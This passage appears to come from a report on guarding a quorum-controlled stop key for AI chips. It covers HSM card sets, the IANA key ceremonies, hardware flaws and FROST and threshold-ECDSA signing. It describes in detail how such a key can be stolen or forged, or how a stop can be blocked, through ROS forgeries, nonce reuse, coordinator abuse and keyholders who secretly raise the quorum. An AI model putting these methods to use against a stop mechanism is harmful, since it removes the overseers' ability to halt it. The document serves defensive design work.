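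A separate administrator card set authorises maintenance. Unless the organisation turned off key recovery when it set up the system, a quorum of administrators can move keys from a lost operator card set to a new one. Two people can therefore gain control of a stop key that has a 5-of-7 operator set and a 2-of-3 administrator set.

Luna keyholders carry USB tokens instead of cards. They use different tokens for signing, administration, auditing and copying keys between devices, and the organisation can split the secret on each kind of token among several people. The domain secret needs particular care because it determines which other HSMs can receive a copy of the key.

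| | Entrust nShield | Thales Luna |
|---|---|---|
| What each keyholder carries | A smartcard | A USB token |
| Largest possible group | 64 | 16 |
| What the quorum rebuilds | A secret that decrypts the stored key | A secret that authenticates the role |
| What can bypass the signing quorum | A smaller administrator card set | A smaller quorum for the domain secret |
| Setting that keeps the key usable after the keyholders leave | Persistent card set | Cached activation |

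In both families, the quorum unlocks the key but doesn't approve individual messages. Once the key is active, the attached computer can send the HSM any number of stop orders to sign. The settings in the last row are for companies that sign all day and don't want to summon staff after every restart. They should be off for a stop key. On an nShield, for example, the key then becomes unusable when someone removes the last card.

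### A safe that would not open

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, staff tried to replace the lock on one of the safes. The lock accepted the combination, but the bolt did not move. At first, staff could not tell whether the controller had misdialed, and repeated attempts were risky because such locks impose increasingly long delays after wrong entries.

The Register (2020) reported that a locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days. The drilling set off further defences inside the lock. Davies recalled worrying that the locksmith would tire and that the officers would have to fly home before the safe opened. Davies (2020) announced on 15 February that the safe was open, and the ceremony went ahead four days late.

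The delay did no harm, because the signatures were for a quarter that began on 1 April. With a stop key, the same delay would have blocked a stop for four days, even with a full quorum of willing keyholders in the building. A quorum protects against absent keyholders, but here a single lock held up the cards. The second site was little help, because each officer serves only one site and the Culpeper boxes belonged to seven other people. An organisation with a stop key should let every keyholder's card work at every site and store the cards so that no single lock can hold up all of them.

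### Keyholders who could not travel

Two months later, the pandemic kept the officers from travelling to the HSMs. They were spread across several continents to make them hard to corrupt together. *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* ranked the options from an ordinary ceremony, to one with only US-based officers, to one with only staff. To hold a staff-only ceremony, IANA could take custody of three officers' box keys or drill the boxes open. Myasoedov (2020) replied on a mailing list that using the credentials without the officers present would destroy confidence in the whole arrangement.

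IANA chose to take custody of officers' box keys. It moved the ceremony from Culpeper to El Segundo, near its own offices, and four of El Segundo's seven officers each posted their key to a different employee. The keys travelled in opaque wrapping inside tamper-evident bags, according to Domain Incite, a news site about domain names. On 23 April seven staff members carried out the ceremony while the officers watched by video and could interrupt. The HSM still required three cards, but because only staff were in the room, the outside quorum depended that day on their honesty and on the officers' ability to spot problems by video.

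The HSM also signed nine months of material instead of three. IANA amended its policy that month to allow this, stored the later signatures and released them a quarter at a time. Pavez (2020), who managed the keys, reported handing over the last batch on 16 November. This worked because nobody expected the officers to change their minds about the root zone. Keyholders who signed nine months of permissions for an AI system could no longer stop it by refusing to sign. To stop it, they would have to trust whoever held the unreleased permissions to destroy them.

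### Presenting a card from a distance

The root's officers had to post their keys because their cards were in California and had to go into a machine there. Some HSMs can use cards remotely. With Entrust's remote administration, a keyholder puts a card into a reader at home. The card and the HSM authenticate each other and set up an encrypted channel, so the computers and networks between them can't read the card's share. The keyholder confirms the HSM's serial number on the reader's own small screen. Several keyholders can do this from different cities, and the HSM counts their cards as if they were in the room. For some Luna models, Thales sells a remote PIN-entry device that lets keyholders gather in one place and unlock an HSM in another.

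IANA requires keyholders to meet so that outsiders can see the device, the bags and the signing computer in person, although the cryptography doesn't require a meeting. Keyholders who present their cards remotely can't make that inspection, and they have to trust someone else to tell them what the HSM is about to sign. Remote presentation also requires a network connection to the HSM or its host, which exposes the device to attacks that a safe would have prevented. That exposure is probably justified for a stop key, since it may be needed urgently and IANA's policy allows 30 days' notice for a ceremony.

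After the pandemic ceremony, Davies, the head of IANA, asked in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* whether the root should rely less on physical distribution and more on "logical sharing of essential elements". An earlier diagram of one way to sign the root, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, shows several independent operators each holding a fragment of the root key itself.

### When the manufacturer leaves the business

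In April 2023, IANA learned that the maker of its Keyper HSMs was ending production and had no successor product. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023), the Keyper could not transfer a private key to another vendor's device. Only other Keypers could use its encrypted backups. IANA could therefore change its hardware only by changing the root key, and servers across the internet would need the new key.

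IANA bought enough spare Keypers to continue for many years, but did not want to depend on unsupported equipment. That same month it generated a replacement root key on Keypers, but it later abandoned that key. IANA narrowed its search for a new device to the Luna and a model from Utimaco, and chose the Luna partly because it has a built-in screen that witnesses can watch. Unlike devices with the highest certification, the Luna does not monitor its case for intrusion while switched off. ICANN accepted this because it would respond to a break-in the same way with either kind of device.

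ICANN planned to generate another new key on the Luna in the second quarter of 2024, publish it in early 2025 and start signing with it on 11 October 2026. *Root KSK Rollover 2026* (Arends, 2026) describes this as only the second change of root key since signing began. The planned switch is three and a half years after the manufacturer's announcement. Verisign had bought the same discontinued model for its own keys and also moved to Thales, as Wessels (2025) announced in *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update*. The two organisations keep their staff strictly apart, but a fault in Thales's products could now affect both.

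A stop key could be in a worse position, because Petrie's chips can't accept a new key. If the last compatible HSM failed, nobody would be able to sign for those chips again. To prepare for this, the organisation could choose an HSM that exports keys to other vendors' devices with a strict quorum's approval, but that gives thieves another way to get the key. Alternatively, the chips could be designed to accept a successor key signed by the old one, but a thief with the old key could then install their own successor.

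### Flaws in the hardware itself

Some flaws let an attacker ignore the quorum altogether. In 2017 Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, described a fault in a code library by the chipmaker Infineon, found in smartcards, security tokens and laptops. The fault, known as ROCA, affected RSA keys, whose secrecy depends on two large random primes. To save time, the library built every prime *p* by the formula

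p = tM + (65537^a mod M)

where *M* is a fixed product of small primes and only *t* and *a* are random. That left so few possibilities that an attacker could work out the private key from the public key. For a 2,048-bit key, the researchers estimated at most about 140 years of work on one processor core, which a well-funded attacker could spread over thousands of rented ones. Estonia had to deal with some 750,000 vulnerable identity cards. The attacker needs no access to the device, and a stop key's public half is in every chip it controls. A card quorum would not have helped at all. The only cure is a new key, generated by sound software.

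In 2019 Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana of the Donjon, Ledger's security team, showed that malformed commands could crash parts of one manufacturer's HSM in ways that let them run their own code inside it. They needed a connection to the HSM but did not need to log in. They could then extract every secret in the device, and a second flaw, in the check on firmware signatures, let them install a permanent back door. The manufacturer issued updates. A quorum enforced by the HSM's software would not have stopped this attack. Keeping the device offline and in a safe would have stopped an attacker on the network, but not one who had tampered with the computer used at the ceremony.

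The nShield vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 affect Entrust's network appliances, including the Connect XC and the 5c, in which a small server surrounds the module that holds the keys. Most require physical access to the appliance. One lets an attacker open the case without leaving evidence and reach a debugging port, and others let the attacker take control of the server as it starts up or erase records of tampering. Even if an attacker controls the server, a stop key protected by an operator card set stays encrypted until enough keyholders present their cards. But the attacker can wait until they do and then insert an unauthorized order. Good locks and frequent inspection matter more for such an appliance than a larger card quorum, and inspectors can't rely on its seals alone.

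A quorum helps most against EUCLEAK, an attack that Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab reported in 2024. He found that Infineon chips leaked information while making ECDSA signatures, the kind that Petrie's chips check. Each ECDSA signature uses a secret random number, and anyone who learns that number can calculate the private key from the signature. The running time of Infineon's code varied slightly with the number, and Roche measured the variation by holding a probe near the opened chip. The attack required a few minutes with the device, about €11,000 of equipment and then hours of computation. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 security evaluations. It affected YubiKey 5 security keys and the YubiHSM 2 until Yubico replaced Infineon's code in new versions.

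If the vulnerable chip is in a keyholder's card, an attacker who copies its key gains one vote and, under a 3-of-7 rule, still needs two more cards. If the chip is in the HSM and the stop key itself makes the signatures, a few minutes with the probe during a ceremony could be enough to steal the whole key. Buying the cards and the HSM from different manufacturers at least prevents a single flaw of this kind from exposing both.

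## Signing jointly with FROST

The alternative to guarding a whole key in an HSM is a threshold signature. *FROST* (Komlo and Goldberg, 2020) introduced the best-known scheme, and *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, RFC 9591) specifies it in detail. Signing a stop command with FROST takes two rounds of messages.

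### A Schnorr signature by one person

FROST produces Schnorr signatures, which are simple enough to work through by hand. This example uses the powers of 2 modulo 23, which repeat every eleven steps because 2¹¹ = 2,048 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. Exponents are therefore counted modulo 11, as the shares were in the earlier secret-sharing example. If the private key is that example's secret, 7, the public key is the remainder of 2⁷ = 128, which is 13. Anyone could recover the 7 by trying all eleven exponents, but the 256-bit keys in real systems have far too many possible values to try.

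To sign a message with private key *s* and public key *Y*, the signer does three things:

1. Pick a random nonce *k* and calculate its commitment, R = 2^k (mod 23).
2. Hash *R*, *Y* and the message together to get a number *c*, the challenge.
3. Calculate z = k + cs (mod 11).

The signature is the pair *R* and *z*. The receiver computes *c* itself and checks that 2^z = R × Y^c. The nonce hides the key, since without it anyone could divide *z* by *c* to get *s*.

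Step 3 only multiplies one secret by a public number and adds the other secret. A group can therefore split both *k* and *s* into pieces, have each member do this calculation on their own pieces, and add up the results. FROST does this, with one complication to prevent a forgery.

### Creating the shares

In the simple setup, a trusted dealer splits the key as in the earlier example, using the line f(x) = 7 + 3x and the shares 10, 2 and 5. The dealer also publishes a commitment to each number in the formula, 2⁷ = 13 and 2³ = 8. Keyholder 3 can then check the share 5 without learning the line, because 2⁵ and 13 × 8³ both leave a remainder of 9. The keyholders must also compare the commitments they received, or a dishonest dealer could give them points on different lines. They have no way to check that the dealer has deleted the key.

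With distributed key generation, every keyholder acts as a dealer for a secret of their own, and the stop key is the sum of those secrets. Suppose the three choose these lines:

| Who chose the line | Line (mod 11) | Value for keyholder 1 | Value for keyholder 2 | Value for keyholder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyholder 1 | 2 + 5x | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Keyholder 2 | 6 + 2x | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| Keyholder 3 | 10 + 7x | 6 | 2 | 9 |
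| Sum | 7 + 3x | 10 | 2 | 5 |

Each keyholder sends the others their values over a private channel, then adds up their own column. The totals are the same shares as before, but nobody has seen the line 7 + 3x or the number 7. The keyholders publish the commitments 2² ≡ 4, 2⁶ ≡ 18 and 2¹⁰ ≡ 12 (mod 23) for their own secrets. Multiplying these gives the public key, 4 × 18 × 12 = 864 ≡ 13 (mod 23).

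Komlo and Goldberg add a step in which each keyholder proves that they know the secret behind their first commitment. Without it, a keyholder could wait to see everyone else's commitments, then publish one calculated to cancel them, leaving a public key whose private half only that keyholder knows. The danger arises when the quorum is at least half the group. If any check fails, Komlo and Goldberg want the group to stop and investigate, because a dishonest keyholder who can abort and rerun the protocol at will can repeat it until the result suits them.

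All this happens only once per key, so speed hardly matters. The keyholders of a stop key should probably meet in person for it, even though they will later sign from home. They can then compare commitments by reading them aloud, and be sure whose computer they are exchanging values with.

### Two rounds and a sum

Now keyholders 1 and 3 need to sign a stop command. Each will calculate a signature share by the formula

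zᵢ = dᵢ + eᵢρᵢ + λᵢsᵢc (mod 11)

where *i* is the keyholder's number. The first two terms are the keyholder's piece of the nonce, and the last is their piece of the key multiplied by the challenge.

| Symbol | Meaning | Keyholder 1 | Keyholder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sᵢ | Key share | 10 | 5 |
| dᵢ and eᵢ | Two secret nonces, new for every signature | 2 and 5 | 4 and 1 |
| Dᵢ and Eᵢ | Their public commitments, 2 to the power of each nonce (mod 23) | 4 and 9 | 16 and 2 |
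| ρᵢ | Binding factor, which ties the nonces to this command and this group | 3 | 6 |
| λᵢ | Weight for this pair of keyholders, as in secret sharing | 7 | 5 |
| c | Challenge, the same for everyone | 5 | 5 |
| zᵢ | Signature share | 4 | 3 |

In round one, each keyholder's computer picks two random nonces, keeps them secret, and sends the coordinator a commitment to each. The coordinator then chooses at least M keyholders to sign.

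In round two, the coordinator sends each of them the stop command and the full list of commitments. Each keyholder reads the command and decides whether to sign it, and their computer checks that its own commitments are on the list. It then calculates everybody's binding factor by hashing the group's public key, the command, the list of commitments and the keyholder's number. With the binding factors it can combine the commitments into one:

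R = (4 × 9³) × (16 × 2⁶) = 9 (mod 23)

Hashing *R*, the public key and the command gives the challenge. The hand-picked 3, 6 and 5 stand in for the outputs of these hashes, which in a real system are numbers of about 256 bits that nobody can choose. The signature shares are

z₁ = 2 + 5 × 3 + 7 × 10 × 5 = 367, which leaves 4

z₃ = 4 + 1 × 6 + 5 × 5 × 5 = 135, which leaves 3

Both computers delete their nonces and send these shares to the coordinator, which adds them to get z = 7. (That *z* equals the private key here is an accident of using such small numbers.) The finished signature is R = 9 and z = 7. To check it, the receiver calculates

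2⁷ = 128, which leaves 13

9 × 13⁵ = 9 × 4 = 36, which also leaves 13

The two sides match, so the signature is valid. The receiver checks it exactly as it would check one person's signature, and can't detect that a group made it. The receiver must support Schnorr signatures, though, and Petrie's chips are built for ECDSA instead.

The coordinator handles only public values, so a thief who takes it over can't learn the key or change the command after keyholders have signed. A dishonest coordinator can still propose a bad command, which keyholders might sign without reading. It can also block a stop by refusing to pass on messages if the group has no other coordinator, so the group should have several ready. Any keyholder's computer can do the job, and Connolly and colleagues also describe a version without a coordinator, in which every signer sends every message to all the others.

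Keyholders can also do round one in advance by publishing a batch of commitments, which leaves only one round for the emergency. But they then have to protect the stored nonces as carefully as the key shares, because anyone who has the two nonces a keyholder used for a signature and the resulting signature share can compute that keyholder's key share.

### The forgery that binding factors prevent

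A simpler protocol would give each keyholder one nonce and no binding factor, so that a signature share was just zᵢ = dᵢ + λᵢsᵢc. It would produce valid signatures, and for a while several published schemes worked much like this. The trouble is that signature shares from different sessions add up. If an honest keyholder takes part in two sessions, with nonces *d* and *d′* and challenges *c* and *c′*, then

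(d + λsc) + (d′ + λsc′) = (d + d′) + λs(c + c′)

The right-hand side is the keyholder's share for a third signature with challenge c + c′. An attacker who can find a forged command with that challenge gets the honest keyholder's share of its signature, even though the keyholder never agreed to sign that command.

Finding one requires many signing sessions at once. Suppose the attacker controls M − 1 keyholders and starts 256 sessions with one honest keyholder, each to sign a harmless test message. The honest keyholder replies with 256 commitments. The attacker has not yet sent its own commitments, so in each session it can choose between two, each of which gives a different challenge. These choices, one for each bit of a 256-bit number, let the attacker make a weighted sum of the challenges equal the challenge of a command to halt every chip. The attacker then completes the sessions and combines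 the honest keyholder's 256 answers with the same weights to produce a 257th signature, which the keyholder never approved.

Drijvers, Edalatnejad and colleagues first showed that attacks of this sort were practical in *On the Security of Two-Round Multi-Signatures* (2019), using a slower way to find the sum. They broke every two-round multi-signature scheme (a related kind of scheme in which all members sign) except those built on a special sort of elliptic curve. Benhamouda, Lepoint and colleagues then found the fast method in *On the (in)security of ROS*, which is named after the underlying problem about systems of equations. They used it to forge a Schnorr blind signature, where the signer doesn't see the message, in a few seconds from 256 open sessions. They showed that it also applies to threshold schemes, including the version of FROST that Komlo and Goldberg published in January 2020.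 *Dimensional eROSion* (2025) has since cut the number of sessions to 192.

Komlo and Goldberg published the fix, which consists of the second nonce and the binding factor, on 19 July 2020. The binding factor, ρ, is a hash of the command and everyone's commitments, so the honest keyholder's combined nonce, d + eρ, changes whenever the attacker changes any of them. The attacker can no longer keep the commitments fixed while adjusting the challenges, and can't combine shares from different sessions into a forged signature.

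A stop key might sign only a few times a year, so its keyholders could do without binding factors and avoid the attack by refusing to have two sessions open at once. But then a dishonest coordinator could open one session and leave it unfinished, preventing them from signing when they were needed.

### What a reused nonce gives away

Every signature share is an equation. An outsider who sees the messages knows z, ρ, λ and c, and doesn't know d, e or s. One equation with three unknowns reveals nothing useful, and a keyholder who picks new nonces each time adds two new unknowns with every equation. If keyholder 1 uses the same two nonces in three sessions with keyholder 3, the attacker has three equations for the same three unknowns. Write *u* for λs, and suppose the hashes and shares are as follows:

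| Session | ρ | c | Signature share | Equation (mod 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 5 | 4 | d + 3e + 5u = 4 |
| Second | 7 | 2 | 1 | d + 7e + 2u = 1 |
| Third | 4 | 9 | 3 | d + 4e + 9u = 3 |

Subtracting the first equation from each of the others removes *d*, and solving the remaining two gives *u* = 4. Dividing 4 by the weight, 7, modulo 11 gives 10, which is keyholder 1's key share. An ordinary Schnorr signature has only one nonce, so using it twice is enough to reveal the key.

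Even a careful keyholder can reuse nonces if their computer crashes between the rounds and restarts from a saved copy that still contains them. Backups of a signing machine should therefore leave nonces out, and a machine that restarts should throw away any session it had open.

Many single-signer systems avoid bad randomness by calculating the nonce from the key and the message, so a nonce repeats only when the signature does. In FROST, this could expose an honest keyholder's key share. A dishonest keyholder could ask for the same command to be signed again and change only their own commitments, which would give the honest keyholder the same nonces but a new challenge. Connolly and colleagues instead have each computer hash 32 fresh random bytes together with its key share. Even if someone can predict the random bytes, they can't work out the nonce without the share. However, the nonce will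 still repeat if the generator produces the same bytes again.

### Finishing when some keyholders stall

Once the coordinator has sent out the list of commitments, every keyholder on it has to answer. The weights and binding factors depend on who is on the list, so if one person's laptop dies, another keyholder can't step in, and the group must start again with a new list. A single wrong signature share also spoils the result. The coordinator can at least find the culprit, because each key share has a public counterpart. Keyholder 1's is 2¹⁰, or 12, and the coordinator can check the share 4 by confirming that 2⁴ and 18 × 12³⁵ leave the same remainder, 16. (The 18 is keyholder 1's part of *R*, and 35 is the weight times the challenge.)

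A keyholder who does not respond is harder to deal with, because the coordinator cannot tell refusal from a slow connection. The coordinator could wait, but there is no clear point at which to give up. It could also try every possible group at once, which means 35 sessions for a 3-of-7 quorum.

*ROAST* (Ruffing, Ronge and colleagues, 2022) describes a better method that wraps around FROST without changing the signature. The coordinator keeps a list of free keyholders. Whenever the list has M names, the coordinator takes them off and starts a session with them. A keyholder who returns a correct signature share goes back on the list, and one who doesn't stays off.

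Suppose all seven keyholders are available. The coordinator starts one session with keyholders 1, 2 and 3 and another with 4, 5 and 6, leaving 7 free. Keyholders 3 and 6 then stop responding, so neither session can finish. But 1 and 2 have done their part and are free again, so they can form a third group with 7 and sign without anyone having to decide how long to wait for 3 and 6.

Each silent or dishonest keyholder can stall only one session at a time. A 3-of-7 quorum can lose four keyholders and still sign, so at worst four sessions stall and the fifth succeeds. In a shorter article also called *ROAST*, Ruffing, Jin and Nick report a test with a 67-of-100 quorum spread over different continents. With 33 signers trying to obstruct it, the other 67 produced a signature within a few seconds.

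ROAST runs several sessions at once, so it depends on the protection of binding factors. It also assumes that a keyholder's computer can rejoin by itself. The software should ask the keyholder once about a command and then answer every session for that command, with new nonces each time. ROAST can't help if fewer than M people are willing to sign.

### A keyholder who secretly raises the quorum

In distributed key generation, every keyholder must choose the right kind of curve, which for a quorum of two is a straight line. *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes*, by the security company Trail of Bits (2024), describes what happens when someone doesn't. Suppose keyholder 3 chooses 10 + 7x + 4x² instead of 10 + 7x. The three keyholders' curves now add up to a parabola, 7 + 3x + 4x², and the shares are 3, 7 and 8.

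The public key is still 13. Each value that keyholder 3 sent out passes the commitment check, since keyholder 3 has published a third commitment to go with the extra term. But when keyholders 1 and 3 combine their shares they get

7 × 3 + 5 × 8 = 61, which leaves 6

and a signature made with 6 fails against the public key. It takes all three shares to get back to 7. Keyholder 3 has turned a 2-of-3 quorum into 3-of-3 and now holds a veto. With a cubic, the key would need four keyholders out of a group of three, and nobody could ever use it.

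To fix the flaw, the software should abort if any keyholder publishes more or fewer than M commitments, where M is the size of the quorum. Trail of Bits found ten pieces of software that didn't check this, including Komlo's reference version of FROST and the Zcash Foundation's library. It noticed the problem because one client, Chainflip, did check. Four of the ten maintainers, including Komlo and the foundation, said they had fixed the flaw or would.

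For a cryptocurrency wallet, Trail of Bits classed this as denial of service. The problem is worse for a stop key, which might go unused for years. The organisation would discover it during the emergency, when three willing keyholders signed and no chip responded. The failure might also look like the fault of an honest keyholder. And if a manufacturer had already built the public key into chips like Petrie's, nobody could repair the damage.

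The group should sign a test message before anyone relies on the key. One successful test isn't enough, because a saboteur can choose a curve on which one quorum's shares work and every other quorum's fail. Testing all 35 quorums of a 3-of-7 group would take an afternoon at most, and would also catch copying errors in the shares.

### Replacing a keyholder

Replacing a FROST keyholder takes more than handing over a card, because the person leaving may keep a copy of their key share. The remaining keyholders can make that copy useless by resharing, which replaces the old shares with new shares of the same private key.

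Suppose keyholder 2 is leaving, and keyholders 1 and 3 do the resharing. Each multiplies their share by their weight, which gives 70 and 25, or 4 and 3 modulo 11. These add up to the private key, 7. Keyholder 1 hides the 4 on a new random line, 4 + 6x, and keyholder 3 hides the 3 on another, 3 + 2x. As in distributed key generation, each sends every member of the new group a point on their line, and each member adds up what they receive. The sum of the lines is 7 + 8x, so the new shares are 4, 1 and 9.

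| | Keyholder 1 | Keyholder 2 | Keyholder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 10 | 2 (the person leaving) | 5 |
| New share | 4 | 1 (the replacement) | 9 |

The public key is still 13, so no receiver needs an update. Old shares don't work with new ones. If the person who left gets keyholder 1's new share, combining it with their own old share gives 6, which is useless. The departing keyholder doesn't have to cooperate, so the procedure still works if they have died or been dismissed. It can also move the key to a larger group or a different quorum.

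But the old shares still work with each other. The old 10 and the old 2 combine to give 7, and a receiver can't distinguish a signature made with old shares from one made with new shares. Everyone who stays must therefore destroy their old share, including any backups. In a 3-of-7 group, at least five of the seven must do this, so that no more than two old shares survive. If only four do, the other three can sign for as long as receivers accept the key, whatever the current group decides.

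Keyholders cannot prove that they have deleted their shares, but their claim to have done so is easier to believe if the shares were kept in devices that won't export them, such as smartcards. When several keyholders leave on bad terms, it is safer to generate a new key, if the receivers can accept one.

Destroying the old shares too soon is also dangerous. Trail of Bits warns that in most schemes of this type, a participant who raises the quorum during resharing could make an existing key permanently unusable, although it found no resharing software with the flaw. Everyone should destroy the old shares only after the new group has made its test signatures.

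### What auditors found in the software

The mathematics has held up since July 2020, and most of the known faults are in programs that use it. Bottinelli, Pornin and Sohl (2023), in *Zcash FROST Security Assessment*, examined the Zcash Foundation's library for the security company NCC Group. In 25 person-days they found eight faults, none of high or critical severity, and the developers fixed all eight. The most worrying for a stop key was that a signer's software did not properly check the list of commitments it received in round two, so a dishonest party could tamper with the list and possibly forge a signature.

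Least Authority's *FROST Demo Security Audit Report* (2025) covers demonstration programs built on that library. Least Authority found no fault in how the programs used distributed key generation, but found six issues elsewhere.

| What the auditors found | What it could allow |
|---|---|
| Signers had no way to check that a message was the one they expected | A dishonest coordinator gets signatures on messages of its own choosing |
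| Importing a contact could overwrite an existing one | An attacker takes a keyholder's place in key generation or signing |
| Nothing checked that a trusted dealer had sent everyone the same commitments | A dishonest dealer hands out inconsistent shares |
| Nonces and keys stayed in memory after use | Someone with full control of the computer reads them |
| The server did not check who belonged to a session | Outsiders send messages into it, although signers can't decrypt them |
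| Two outside components were out of date | An attacker exploits their published flaws |

An organisation could run FROST correctly and still lose control of its stop key through the first of these flaws. If keyholders' computers sign whatever they receive, whoever controls the coordinator controls the key, and the quorum gives no protection. The contact flaw is almost as serious, because an attacker who poses as a keyholder during key generation receives a real share.

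Least Authority marked all six as resolved by April 2025. The developers added warnings about the dealer's commitments rather than a check, arguing that users have to compare them outside the program. The auditors also noted that the demonstration could not yet refresh shares, so an organisation building on it would have to add resharing itself.

### An attacker who picks victims along the way

Komlo and Goldberg proved that forging a FROST signature is as hard as calculating a private key from a public one, provided the attacker controls fewer than M keyholders. Proofs of this kind usually also assume that the attacker picks those keyholders before the protocol begins. A real attacker could watch a few signing sessions to see who takes part, then decide whose laptop to steal. Cryptographers call a scheme adaptively secure if it withstands such an attacker.

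Until 2025, it was an open question whether FROST stays secure against an attacker who chooses which keyholders to take over as the attack proceeds. Part of that question is still open. In *On the Adaptive Security of FROST*, Crites, Katz and colleagues (2025) proved, on the same assumptions as the earlier proofs, that it does if the attacker takes over at most half of M − 1 keyholders, where M is the number needed to sign. That limit is one keyholder for a 3-of-7 quorum and two for 5-of-7. To cover all M − 1, they also had to assume that a new mathematical problem is hard. They proved this for some combinations of group size and quorum, but not for all.

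*A Plausible Attack on the Adaptive Security of Threshold Schnorr Signatures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) explains why some such assumption is unavoidable. Without needing signature shares from anyone, the attacker uses the group's public key and the public counterparts of the key shares to build a forged commitment. The attacker then looks for a set of fewer than M keyholders whose shares would be enough to complete the signature, and breaks into exactly those. Nobody knows a fast way to find such a set. If someone discovered one, FROST and many similar schemes would fail against an adaptive attacker while remaining secure against one who chose targets in advance. *On the Adaptive Security of Threshold Schnorr Signatures* (Crites, 2026), a talk at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, stressed that a scheme without a proof isn't necessarily insecure. But NIST, in its draft call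 for threshold schemes, strongly prefers those that have a proof.

The gap in the proof hardly matters for a group of seven, because there are only 21 ways to choose two keyholders. An attacker who had to choose in advance could guess which two an adaptive attacker would end up with, and would be right at least one time in 21. So if an adaptive attack on a 3-of-7 quorum worked, an attack with the keyholders chosen in advance would work at least a twenty-first as often, and the older proofs rule that out. With 64 signers to choose out of 128, the number of possible sets has 38 digits, so the chance of guessing correctly is too small for the argument to be useful.

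Larger groups may prefer one of the newer variants. *Adaptively Secure Partially Non-Interactive Threshold Schnorr Signatures in the AGM* (Bacho, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Fully Adaptive FROST with Identifiable Aborts from AOMDL* (Baecker, Gerhart and colleagues, 2025) each present a two-round scheme that is secure against an adaptive attacker who controls M − 1 keyholders and doesn't need the new assumption. The second also lets the coordinator identify a keyholder who sends a bad share. Both differ from the protocol in RFC 9591, so the existing audits don't cover them, and a small group of keyholders benefits more from audited software than from the stronger proof.

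## Threshold ECDSA and the attacks that extract its key

Petrie's chips check ECDSA signatures, so a group signing for them can't use FROST and needs a threshold ECDSA protocol instead. Such a protocol lets keyholders produce an ordinary ECDSA signature from their key shares. Cryptocurrency companies have used these protocols for years to guard large sums. The protocols are much more complicated than FROST, and researchers have repeatedly found versions in which one dishonest signer could work out the whole key. In May 2026 a thief extracted a key this way and stole about $10.7 million.

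### A formula that multiplies two secrets

An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*. The signer picks a secret nonce *k*, derives *r* from it, and calculates

s = (h + rx) / k (mod 11)

where *h* is a hash of the message and *x* is the private key. As before, 11 stands in for a prime of about 256 bits. A Schnorr signer multiplies the private key only by a public number, so each keyholder can work on their own share. An ECDSA signer has to divide one secret by another.

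Many protocols therefore have the group share the inverse of the nonce, u = 1/k, which turns the formula into s = uh + r(ux). Suppose keyholders 1 and 3 from the earlier example are signing. Their weighted key shares are 4 and 3, which add up to the private key, 7. They choose 2 and 3 as their pieces of *u*, so *u* is 5. The product *ux* is then

(2 + 3) × (4 + 3) = 2 × 4 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 4 + 3 × 3 = 35, which leaves 2

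Keyholder 1 can calculate 2 × 4 alone, and keyholder 3 can calculate 3 × 3. Each of the two middle products multiplies one keyholder's secret by the other's.

zkSecurity's *Why threshold ECDSA is trickier than it looks* also explains how the group gets from *u* back to the nonce, which it needs for *r*. The keyholders multiply *u* by another shared random number, say 6, and publish the result. Here that is 30, which leaves 8 and reveals nothing about *u*. Anyone can invert 8 to get 7, and 7 × 6 = 42 leaves 9, which is 1/5. In the real protocol, the keyholders do the last multiplication on a public curve point that hides the 6, so nobody sees the nonce. But this step needs a product of two shared secrets too.

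### Turning a product into a sum

The two keyholders need to split each middle product into two numbers that add up to it, one for each of them. Most protocols do this with Paillier encryption, which allows some arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Multiplying two ciphertexts adds the numbers inside them, and raising a ciphertext to a power multiplies the number inside by the exponent.

Each keyholder has a Paillier key, whose public part is a modulus *N*, the product of two secret primes. If keyholder 1's primes are 3 and 5, *N* is 15. To encrypt *m* with a random number *t*, anyone can calculate 16^m × t^15 (mod 225), where 16 is N + 1 and 225 is N². The keyholders convert 2 × 3 as follows:

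| Step | Calculation (mod 225) | Number inside |
|---|---|---|
| Keyholder 1 encrypts 2, using the random number 7 | 16² × 7¹⁵, which leaves 58 | 2 |
| Keyholder 3 raises this to the power of 3 | 58³, which leaves 37 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Keyholder 3 encrypts a random mask, 4, using the random number 13 | 16⁴ × 13¹⁵, which leaves 52 | 4 |
| Keyholder 3 multiplies the two ciphertexts and sends back the result | 37 × 52, which leaves 124 | 6 + 4 = 10 |

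Keyholder 1 knows the primes and can decrypt 124 to get 10. Keyholder 3 keeps −4. The two numbers add up to 6, but keyholder 3 never saw the 2, and the mask prevents keyholder 1 from working out the 3. Real moduli have about 2,048 bits. The masks in current designs have about 1,280 bits, which is easily enough to hide a 256-bit secret.

Each pair of signers does this conversion four times per signature, once in each direction for each of the two kinds of product. Three signers need 12 conversions, and twelve signers need 264.

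The main protocols are named after their authors and dates. Lindell17 is for two signers. GG18 and GG20, by Rosario Gennaro and Steven Goldfeder, support larger groups, and CGGMP, first published in 2020, is their successor. DKLs23 replaces Paillier encryption with oblivious transfer, in which one party offers two messages and the other receives one without the sender learning which.

### Proofs that keep a signer honest

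The conversion is safe only if both keyholders follow the rules. Suppose keyholder 1 encrypts 1,000 instead of 2, and the modulus is larger than the result. Keyholder 3 sends back 1,000 × 3 + 4 = 3,004, and keyholder 1 can read keyholder 3's secret, 3, from the thousands digit.

To prevent this, keyholders attach zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a secret number meets some condition without revealing the number. CGGMP uses these five, among others:

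| Proof | What it shows | What a dishonest signer could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Π-mod | The signer's Paillier modulus has exactly two prime factors | Hide small factors in the modulus and learn other signers' secrets piece by piece |
| Π-fac | Neither factor is too small | The same, with one small factor |
| Π-enc-elg | The encrypted piece of the nonce is in the allowed range | Read another signer's key share from one reply |
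| Π-aff-g | The reply uses the right secrets and a mask of the right size | Spoil signatures without being identified, or bias the nonce |
| Π-elog | The signer fixed a random number before seeing the others' | Cancel the others' numbers so that the signature is invalid |

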